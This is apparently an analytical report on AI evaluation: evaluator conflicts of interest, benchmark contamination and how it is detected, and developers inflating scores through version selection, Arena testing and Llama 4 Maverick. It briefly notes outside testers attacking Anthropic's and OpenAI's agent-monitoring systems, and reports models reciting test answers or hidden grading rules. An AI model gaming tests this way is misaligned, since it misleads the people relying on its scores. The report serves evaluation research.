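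METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. Under its policy, staff consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if the full details of a conflict were public. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, applied this test to the whole field. He asked how people would feel if the same donors, charities and staff connected oil companies with the groups that inspect them. He expected to hear that some donors had moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees had sold theirs, but he thought the overall structure mattered more than anyone's intentions.

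The complaints about companies and about effective altruism suggest opposite biases. Friends at Anthropic might make an evaluator too gentle, while donors who fear extinction might make one too alarmed. These biases don't cancel out, since an evaluator could exaggerate the dangers of AI in general and still go easy on a particular company. METR's donors are also more varied than the criticism suggests. They include funds with roots in effective altruism, but also the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute.

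Evaluators' independence may depend more on the jobs and model access they hope to get than on the jobs they have held. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined a standard that evaluators had written for themselves and found that its checks missed pending job offers. He also argued that the standard can't stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. An evaluator who writes a harsh review may not get the next model to test.

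METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that METR depends on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced the study. METR let companies withdraw silently, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and removed some interesting supporting details without noting this in the text. METR deserves credit for disclosing these compromises, and other evaluators may well make the same ones without mentioning them.

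Small teams face these temptations too. Early access lets a tester publish on launch day, when the most people are paying attention. In December 2024 the president of the ARC Prize Foundation appeared in OpenAI's launch broadcast for o3 to present the model's record score on the foundation's puzzles. The score was genuine, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have invited a tester who had found an embarrassing weakness. A good benchmark can also lead to a job. Tim Hua published his test of AI-induced psychosis as an individual in 2025, and he now works at METR. Other testers might hope for an offer from a developer.

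Unpaid testers may be especially tempted by attention. Almost nobody will be interested in a test on which every model scores between 70 and 75, but one that finds a "lunatic" among them gets into the news. A lone tester chooses the questions, weights and headline, often after seeing some results, and can easily end up with the most dramatic ranking without meaning to mislead anyone. This bias is easy to mistake for independence because it works against the developers. Fixing the scoring rule before the first run would remove much of the bias.

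### The fight over who can publish what

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. The company soon named a partner, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. If Anthropic spread its share evenly, it would spend as much in three months as Coefficient Giving has given Epoch since 2022.

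Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has a second conflict of interest because it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it set up a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. A damning report from Faculty, which is part of Accenture, could therefore reduce sales elsewhere in the company. Payment by the developer may become normal anyway, because an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to retain a third party for an independent audit every year (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

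Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. They were worried that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Ideas included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

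Both ideas would protect secrets, but both have drawbacks. Staff are less likely to tell an evaluator about a problem if a colleague is listening. And with so few evaluators, a ban on working at two companies at once would make it harder to compare the companies. It is also hard to separate secrets from safety information. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. This happened a few weeks later, when Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research.

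Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarised the companies' replies. Anthropic said Reuters' account didn't fit all of its work, because evaluators it has worked with before decide on their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, Anthropic reserves the right to approve each report until those firms know its models. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can disclose large cuts.

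Anthropic's distinction makes sense as a precaution against accidental leaks. But if Faculty counts as a new firm, the evaluator Anthropic pays is also the one whose reports it can hold back. A sign-off right with a fixed end date would be much easier to defend.

The sources told Reuters that both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight*, emphasised that Anthropic had no veto over publication, while EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, emphasised that it could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both are right, and the redactions could include a report's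 most interesting findings.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approved of the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### Is a small team freer?

A hobbyist who buys access like any other customer can decide independently what to publish, having signed no agreement that gives the developer a say over the results. The developer doesn't supervise the work or edit the report, and the tester is free to study its competitors too. The developer could still close the account, though legal protections for researchers might reduce that threat. It would struggle to do this quietly, and someone else could rerun a public test from a different account.

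The drawback of this freedom is that a small team can't examine anything the developer doesn't sell. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Prompts sent through the API could not have revealed those weaknesses. Such access is new even for professional evaluators, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* observes that without it, it is hard to judge whether a company's internal safeguards are good enough.

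A small team also can't test a model during the months when a company uses it internally before selling it, or find out why a model behaves badly. Spiral-Bench could show that Claude 4 Sonnet encouraged a simulated user's delusions, but only someone with access to the training records could look for the cause.

Flattery and invented facts show up in the product, so an outsider can measure them reasonably well and has little to gain from signing a confidentiality agreement. But a small team that wanted to look for sabotage inside a company's own systems would have to negotiate the same kind of access as METR, with much less money and no reputation to bargain with.

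## How does contamination distort scores, and can small teams prevent it?

If a small team publishes its benchmark questions, AI models can learn the answers. Contamination, a model's exposure to benchmark questions or answers before or during a test, can add anything from a fraction of a point to tens of points to a score. Outsiders can seldom prove that it has happened in the closed models that matter most. Small teams can limit the distortion by hiding some questions and replacing them often. They can't rule out contamination, because they have to send the questions to the developer's computers to test a closed model.

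### How questions leak

Developers train models on so much web text that it can easily include a published benchmark. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched the web for questions from six multiple-choice tests and found between 1% and 47% of them, depending on the test. The search fees were about $900, so a small team could afford to check its own questions this way.

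Taking the original file down doesn't help much once people have copied the questions or discussed the solutions. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, 2023) studied two collections of programming and mathematics problems. They found that GPT models' success on a problem was related to when the problem was released and how popular it was on the code-sharing site GitHub, which they considered strong evidence of contamination.

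Testing a closed model exposes even a private test set to the model's developer, because every question has to be sent to the developer's servers. The developer usually receives only the questions, but it could pay experts to answer them. Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests, ran closed models on an unpublished set of arithmetic problems. Its researchers believed that developers don't normally train on such material, but they held back a few finished problems in case they were wrong.

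Models that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an Alibaba research agent on six medical tests. On one older test, it could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. After it opened a page with both the question and the answer, it was right more than 95% of the time on most of the tests. This inflated scores by at most 4%. Google's Gemini Deep Research also opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another test. A tester can prevent this by turning off web access, unless searching is part of the skill being measured.

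### What a leak does to a score

Suppose that a share c of the questions has leaked. If a model gets a share p of unseen questions right and a share m of leaked ones, then

observed score = (1 − c)p + cm.

A model that can answer 60% of unseen questions will score 66% instead of 60% if 15% of the benchmark's questions have leaked and it remembers every leaked answer (0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.66). This assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest.

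A leak inflates a model's score by c(m − p), where c is the share of questions leaked, m is the model's accuracy on those questions after seeing them, and p is its accuracy without the leak. A weak model therefore gains more than a strong one. If 15% of the questions leak and the model memorises them perfectly, a true score of 20% rises by 12 points, while a true score of 95% rises by less than one. If two models have memorised the same questions, their order stays the same but the gap between them shrinks. The ranking can be wrong when only one model has seen the questions. With the same 15% leak, a model with a true score of 60% would score 66% and rank above an uncontaminated model that scores 63%.

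Models don't always retain what they were trained on. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks with four options each, where the right option depended on an arbitrary fact that a model couldn't work out by reasoning. Singh then trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks. The copies scored about 25%, the same as guessing, on tasks whose facts they hadn't been trained on, and 28% to 36% on the rest. If 15% of a test's tasks had leaked, that gain of 3.2 to 10.7 points on the leaked tasks would raise the overall score by only 0.5 to 1.6 points.

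Singh's figures aren't typical of real leaks, because Singh chose how strongly the extra training affected the models. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), intensive deliberate contamination raised accuracy by about 2 to 79 points. No standard correction could cover that range, and an outsider normally knows only the observed score, not c, p or m.

### Catching a model that has seen the test

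The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-3 and flagged more than 90% of the examples in three reading tests, which left too few clean examples for a good comparison. Some matches were harmless, such as news snippets that also appeared in a translation test. Text matching misses reworded or translated questions, and outsiders can rarely try it. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) points out that developers disclose little about their training data even when anyone can download the model.

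Testers can make test files easier to find in training data by putting a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, in every file. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the string, and a model that can reproduce it was almost certainly trained on a marked file. But the string doesn't protect the test if a developer ignores it or if somebody copies a question without it.

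#### Reciting the test

Another check is to give a model the first half of a question and see whether it can complete the rest. A good model may complete a predictable sentence without having seen it before, so *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) used a stricter version. It gave four base models (models that haven't yet had chat training) a few solved examples and one question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems from HumanEval, a programming test, in the right order and with the official solutions, and reproduced the misspelling "examble". This is very hard to explain unless the test was in the training data.

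The researchers counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced all of it along with the official answer. They then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's and Tencent's models lost less than two points each.

That penalty is probably too harsh, since a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. The table shows how ERNIE did on the questions it didn't recite.

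| Benchmark | Questions recited (%) | Normal score (%) | Score with recited questions marked wrong (%) | Accuracy on the other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3 | 100.0 | 3.7 | about 100 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86.5 |

On GSM8K, for example, ERNIE hadn't recited 19.9% of the questions, and it answered 17.2% of the whole test correctly from that group, an accuracy of about 86.5%. If those questions were really new to it, the leak added about 5 points to its score, not the full 74 it earned on recited questions. But a model that can recite four fifths of a test has probably seen the rest too, so 86.5% may also be inflated, and the leak's effect on the score is uncertain even though the leak itself is well established.

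The same researchers also looked for leaks of hidden grading rules. They cite a report that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, in 23% of its attempts, while Kimi K3 never did. In their own check, a related model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did so on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. In one example, the model listed the four vocal ranges that a hidden test required for a Bach-style chorale, but it could have known these without seeing the test, because music textbooks also give standard vocal ranges. The original report offers better evidence, since it found that Kimi K3.1 kept following an old rule after somebody had edited the task to contradict it.

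#### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that limits false alarms. If a benchmark's author shuffles the questions before publishing them, a model that has never seen the file is no more likely to favor the published order than any other. The test compares the probability the model assigns to the questions in that order with the probability it assigns to random reshuffles. Without contamination, the published order would get a higher probability than all of 99 reshuffles only 1 time in 100.

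*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a test's questions in their published order than in shuffled orders. In a trial on a small model, the method detected every test that had been planted in the training data at least ten times. It found little sign of contamination in four public models, although *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later used it and flagged several others. The method can't detect answers that leaked through scattered discussions, because those don't preserve the order of the questions. It also needs the model's probabilities, which developers increasingly withhold. Still, a small team can shuffle its questions before publication at no cost, which makes this check possible later.

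#### Newly written twins

A tester can also write a new test that closely resembles the old one and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) with GSM1k, a test written to resemble GSM8K. They kept 1,205 of 2,108 human-written problems. Human checkers shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The checkers solved old and new problems at about the same speed.

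Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, especially those in the Phi and Mistral families, but the frontier models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Their training data may have been cleaner, but Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that strong models had learned to do the arithmetic, whether or not they had seen the old problems. In the formula, p was so close to m that a leak hardly affected the score. A twin can therefore miss a leak if the test has become easy. By 2026, ERNIE could recite most of GSM8K, but a twin might have shown only a small drop.

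#### Closed and reasoning models

These checks work worst on the models that small teams most want to test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated models and tested ten detection methods on them. A short round of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, hid much of the evidence but left the scores inflated. When the contamination came at the end of training, most methods did little better than guessing.

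*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check that a small team could afford, with at most 3,200 API calls per test. It measures whether showing a model related documents improves its predictions of the next word. The documents usually improve predictions on unfamiliar text but tend to worsen them on text the model has memorised. The check worked very well on 11 older open models whose training data was known. It was unreliable on Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which replied conversationally instead of continuing the text, and gave unclear results for recent Chinese models. It also requires the tester to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some developers no longer allow on newer models. A clean result from a closed model is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the test.

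### How OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Leaked answers and faulty grading made scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited programming benchmark, hard to trust. The benchmark contains 500 real bugs from 12 public software projects, and for each one a model has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI worked with software engineers to select the tasks in 2024, but stopped reporting scores in February 2026 for the reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026).

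OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce official fixes or exact details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini recited details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 could see the official answers while asking questions, so OpenAI used another AI judge to check that it hadn't given them away. OpenAI published examples but no count of memorised tasks, so the published results don't show how much contamination raised any model's score.

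OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For instance, one hidden test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge would be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

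The faults also made the leak more useful, because a model trained on the official fix can use the right name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes. At that level, a higher score could easily come from memorized fixes rather than improved programming ability.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. It withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). By then the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new tests specifically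 for AI models.

An individual had also audited all of SWE-bench Pro and reported in a LessWrong discussion, *swe bench pro is even worse*, that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable and that the maintainers hadn't replied to a message about it. One person could do this work because the tasks were public, but the problem didn't get much attention until a large developer raised it. SWE-bench Verified stayed in use even after OpenAI abandoned it. CAISI included it in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 two months later, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still describes the benchmark but now labels it "Flawed".

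### Hidden, fresh and generated questions

Keeping questions private is the simplest defence, and it blocks leaks through the web. It works less well against a developer that saves the questions each time its model is tested. Repeated submissions can also reveal information about a hidden test through the scores, even if nobody reads the questions. A trusted host could run the test without showing the developer the questions, but this requires funding and the developer's cooperation.

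A team can also publish half of its questions, hide the other half, and compare the scores, but this takes more questions than most small teams have. With 100 questions in each half and a true score of around 60%, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 7 points (√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.07), so the team couldn't reliably distinguish the 6-point inflation in the earlier example from chance. For 6 points to equal two standard errors, each half would need more than 500 questions, and AI4Math has only 105 in total.

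Fresh questions give better protection, at least at first. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add new questions, so a tester can use ones that came out after a model's training ended. But developers don't always say when training ended. New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes it difficult to compare a model from March with one from October. The tester can rerun the older models on the new questions, but has to pay for that each time, in addition to writing the questions.

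Software can generate questions much more cheaply by changing the numbers in a template or rewriting a piece of code. Zhang and colleagues object that such variations cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. The variations also may not remove the benefit of a leak. In Singh's experiment, models still gained 3.2 to 10.3 points when the leaked tasks were reworded, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when their structure was changed too. A generator needs to change what the model has to work out, not just the names and numbers.

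*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) mentions a more radical solution, a benchmark of unsolved scientific questions, which have no answers to leak. But checking a model's answers may take an expert or a formal proof, and few small teams can pay for experts.

Paech's Spiral-Bench is partly protected from contamination because it has no answer key and its conversations develop differently each time. But its 30 opening messages, earlier conversations and scoring code are public. A model trained on them could learn to be careful in those conversations without becoming safer elsewhere. Paech could check for this by keeping a second set of opening messages private and replacing them from time to time.

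### The cost of secrecy

Secrecy also hides a tester's mistakes. Outsiders found wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam and broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they could read the questions and tasks. If a lone tester had kept the same material private, developers would have had to trust the scores or ignore them. A company with a bad result could reasonably ask to see the evidence, but showing it would spoil the questions for the next test.

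Epoch AI has to make this trade-off too. For most of the benchmarks it runs, readers who solve a puzzle that keeps out bots can see the models' full answers. For FrontierMath, they can see answers to only ten public problems. Epoch has a reputation and a staff to support its word about the rest, but a new one-person benchmark does not.

A delayed release is a good compromise. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it. A small team could publish a sample of each batch of questions immediately and the rest when it retires the batch. With the scores, it could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the question file that doesn't reveal its contents. Once the questions are released, anyone can use the hash to check that the team hasn't changed them.

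Private questions may also measure something different from the public ones. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. It measures the gap between a model's published score and how well the model satisfied the customers whose needs most closely matched the benchmark. Replacing public benchmarks with private ones narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13, but widened it on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

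The reason is that the simulated private tests rewarded a slightly different mix of skills from the public ones. For example, the public clinical test mostly rewarded knowledge, while the private one gave more credit for general reasoning. The simulated developers had invested heavily in reasoning, so their scores rose even though their models were no more useful to customers. When Dave and colleagues gave the private tests exactly the same mix of skills as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared.

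Because the researchers chose both that mismatch and the formula for customer satisfaction, the simulation can't show how often private tests go wrong in practice. They present it as a way to generate hypotheses and write that it "predicts no real market". The hypothesis still suggests an easy precaution for small teams. If a team writes all its questions before randomly choosing which to hide, the public sample will give readers a fair idea of what the hidden questions measure.

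## What happens when developers train or select models against a benchmark?

A developer can raise its benchmark score even if none of the questions has leaked. It can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, which typically adds a few points. It can tune a special version for the test and release a different one, which can add much more. It can also train the model on tasks that resemble the test. This is harder to judge, because it sometimes gives customers a better model.

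### Publishing the best of many versions

A benchmark score depends partly on which questions the tester happened to write. If a model can answer 60% of all the questions a tester might have written, its score on 200 of them has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. Suppose a developer makes ten versions that are all this good. On average, the highest of their scores will be about 1.54 standard errors above the true figure, so the developer can truthfully publish a score of about 65.3%. The same version's expected score on 200 new questions is still 60%.

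This assumes that the versions' errors are unrelated. In practice, versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so their scores move together and the developer has less luck to choose from. If ρ is the correlation between the versions' scores, then roughly

inflation = e(k) × standard error × √(1 − ρ),

where k is the number of versions and e(k) is the expected highest of k random draws from a standard bell curve. The table applies this to the same 200 questions and a true score of 60%.

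| Versions tested | Expected best score, ρ = 0 (%) | ρ = 0.46 (%) | ρ = 0.90 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.0 | 61.4 | 60.6 |
| 10 | 65.3 | 63.9 | 61.7 |
| 27 | 66.9 | 65.1 | 62.2 |
| 100 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 62.7 |

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured two correlations in one family of small Qwen models. The correlation was 0.90 question by question, but only 0.46 for overall scores. The overall score was the average of two tests, and the smaller test, with 1,319 questions against 14,042, accounted for 91% of the chance variation. Selecting the model with the best overall score would therefore have inflated that score more than the 0.90 correlation suggests.

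Outsiders rarely know how many versions of a model a developer tried. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many undisclosed versions a developer could have tried before its published lead might be due to chance. They checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of downloadable models. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to distinguish from chance even if the developer had tested only one version. In one of the other three, the lead would also become indistinguishable from chance if the developer had tried three versions. Hidden selection therefore hardly matters for most adjacent models, because their order meant very little to begin with. A small team can list such models as tied.

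Selection can also find a model that really is better. If the versions' true abilities vary as much as their luck does, the best of ten will score about 7.5 points above the average version, and about half of that lead will reflect greater ability. A good test is a sensible way for developers to choose between versions, but publishing the score they used for choosing is a problem because part of the lead is luck.

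### The dispute over Arena

LMArena, the voting site, let developers test unreleased models in private. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers, to see who benefited. They found 27 unreleased models from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic labs on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the same leaderboard.

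The simulation is the weakest part of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. According to the summary of results, testing ten versions adds about 100 rating points, but according to the detailed text, testing twenty adds about 50. Either could be right, depending on how much the versions differ. A 100-point gain from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a 50-point gain from twenty requires only about 27. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had picked the standard deviation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in.

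The live experiments are more convincing. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to LMArena without disclosing that they were identical. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied, correctly, that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. But a developer who can keep the higher score still gains 17 points by luck. If the margins of about 21 points either way are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is between 10 and 11 points, and the best of ten identical copies would score about 16 points too high. This is far below 100 points, but it could still move a model up several places.

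LMArena also said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it published scores only for models the developer released. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed with a similar early reply because he thought it did not address the paper's point. Publishing only the released model's score is little protection if the developer used the scores to decide which model to release.

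The rules have since become stricter. LMArena first promised to mark a score as provisional if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current policy, which treats the score of every anonymously tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. The new votes gradually remove the advantage of having picked a version that scored well by luck, but that advantage can still affect the score on launch day, when most people look. Developers may also still test several versions and withdraw any of them. Arena has not adopted the proposals by Singh and colleagues to publish every result and to cap private testing at, for example, three versions at a time.

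A small team can mostly avoid the problem by testing only models that are already on sale, using questions that developers can't run themselves. If a test is fully public, developers can run it before launch. xAI did this with EQ-Bench on Grok 4.1 and could have tested any number of versions, though there is no evidence that it did.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The launch text, reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta had released. In a statement Willison also quoted, LMArena said that Meta had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard.

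The downloadable version did much worse. TechEdt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of them already fairly old, and quoted a user who found it in 32nd place.

Meta hadn't clearly broken a rule. According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site didn't specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta didn't disclose that the rating was for a different model from the one people could download. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was founding his own company and had other complaints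 about Meta, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes. He wasn't a neutral witness, but his account fits what LMArena had said nine months earlier.

This comes closer to accountability than most of the cases in which outsiders criticised a developer. LMArena stated what it expected of developers, Meta had to answer questions from the press, and its model lost its place on the leaderboard. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved. But outsiders could catch the switch quickly because Meta had released the model for anyone to download and test. With a closed model, they can't check that the version behind a record score is the one customers get. Arena now asks developers to confirm in writing that the versions match when they want a score listed before the public release. After the launch, a small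 team can buy access through an ordinary account and test the version it receives.

### What scores reveal about a hidden test

Even a private test set gives something away each time the tester reports a score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in machine learning competitions, where teams submit answers to the same hidden test again and again. They describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject:

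1. Fill in many answer sheets at random and submit them all.
2. Keep the sheets that score at least half.
3. Answer each question the way most of the kept sheets did.

Each kept sheet is only slightly better than chance, but the majority vote combines these advantages. On 200 true-or-false questions, 100 random sheets are enough to produce a final sheet that scores about 65%, though it would get only 50% on new questions.

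An AI developer that keeps every change that raises a model's score, and drops every change that lowers it, exploits the same feedback as someone who submits random answers, but more slowly. Some of the changes it keeps will have raised the score only by chance.

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, the team sees its previous best again. One version sets the margin automatically at s/√n, where n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the new submission and the previous best. If two versions of a model get different results on a fifth of 200 questions, the margin is about 3.2 percentage points, so a developer whose model improved from 60% to 62% would still see 60%.

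With ordinary scoring, the attack inflates a score by an amount that grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions. The Ladder's worst-case error grows far more slowly, with the cube root of log(kn)/n. The Ladder also seems to do honest contestants little harm, since the ranking hardly changed when Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on the website Kaggle.

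The mathematical guarantee is weak for small tests, however. For ten submissions and 200 questions, the formula allows an error of about 34 percentage points, ignoring an unknown constant. Halving that error takes eight times as many questions, or between five and six times as many with the randomised version in Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017). One participant with many accounts may also get around the method, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

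The Ladder also hides declines, which is a worse drawback for accountability. It is based on the assumption that researchers care only whether they have beaten the previous best, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle. Customers also need to know when a new model is worse than the old one. A small team could use the Ladder for developers who want feedback before a release, then publish the full score once the model is on sale, whether the score rose or fell.

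### Training on tasks that resemble the test

A developer can also train a model on thousands of questions like those in a benchmark without using any from the benchmark itself. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) showed how much this had distorted comparisons among earlier models. They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of computing, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, an arithmetic test. After the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, both leads shrank to about half a point.

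Memorised questions could also have produced the original leads, so the researchers changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, the software checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and the newer models had no advantage. When the researchers listed the same answers as multiple-choice options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when the researchers removed the options. The newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice, so their higher scores didn't necessarily reflect more knowledge.

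Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this to the 1968 Mexico City Olympics, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and everyone took it up. The researchers likewise propose giving every model the same preparation before a test. A small team can seldom do that with closed models, but anyone can change a test's format.

Their models are now very old, and newer evidence on whether training for a benchmark improves performance elsewhere is mixed. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examined public models tuned for SWE-bench, a bug-fixing test. These models did much better on SWE-bench than the models they were based on, but generally no better on two other sets of programming tasks. In the paper's own experiments, models tuned for a single task scored lower on other tests in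 13 cases and higher in five.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reported a more encouraging result. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks raised a model's scores by 7.6 to 20 points on four benchmarks released after the researchers had collected their training data. The smallest gain was from zero to five of 66 tasks, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the combined improvement is very unlikely to be chance. The model also improved on two tests that ran it in software it hadn't used in training. This looks like a real gain in skill, and a developer that achieves such gains by training for a benchmark benefits its customers.

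Training on data from Arena is a less encouraging example. Developers receive many of the prompts that visitors type in, and Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month. They also trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a small Llama model on a test called ArenaHard. The copy trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but its MMLU score was slightly lower, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to its live site. The objection is fair, and it means the experiment can't show how much developers have gained on Arena itself.

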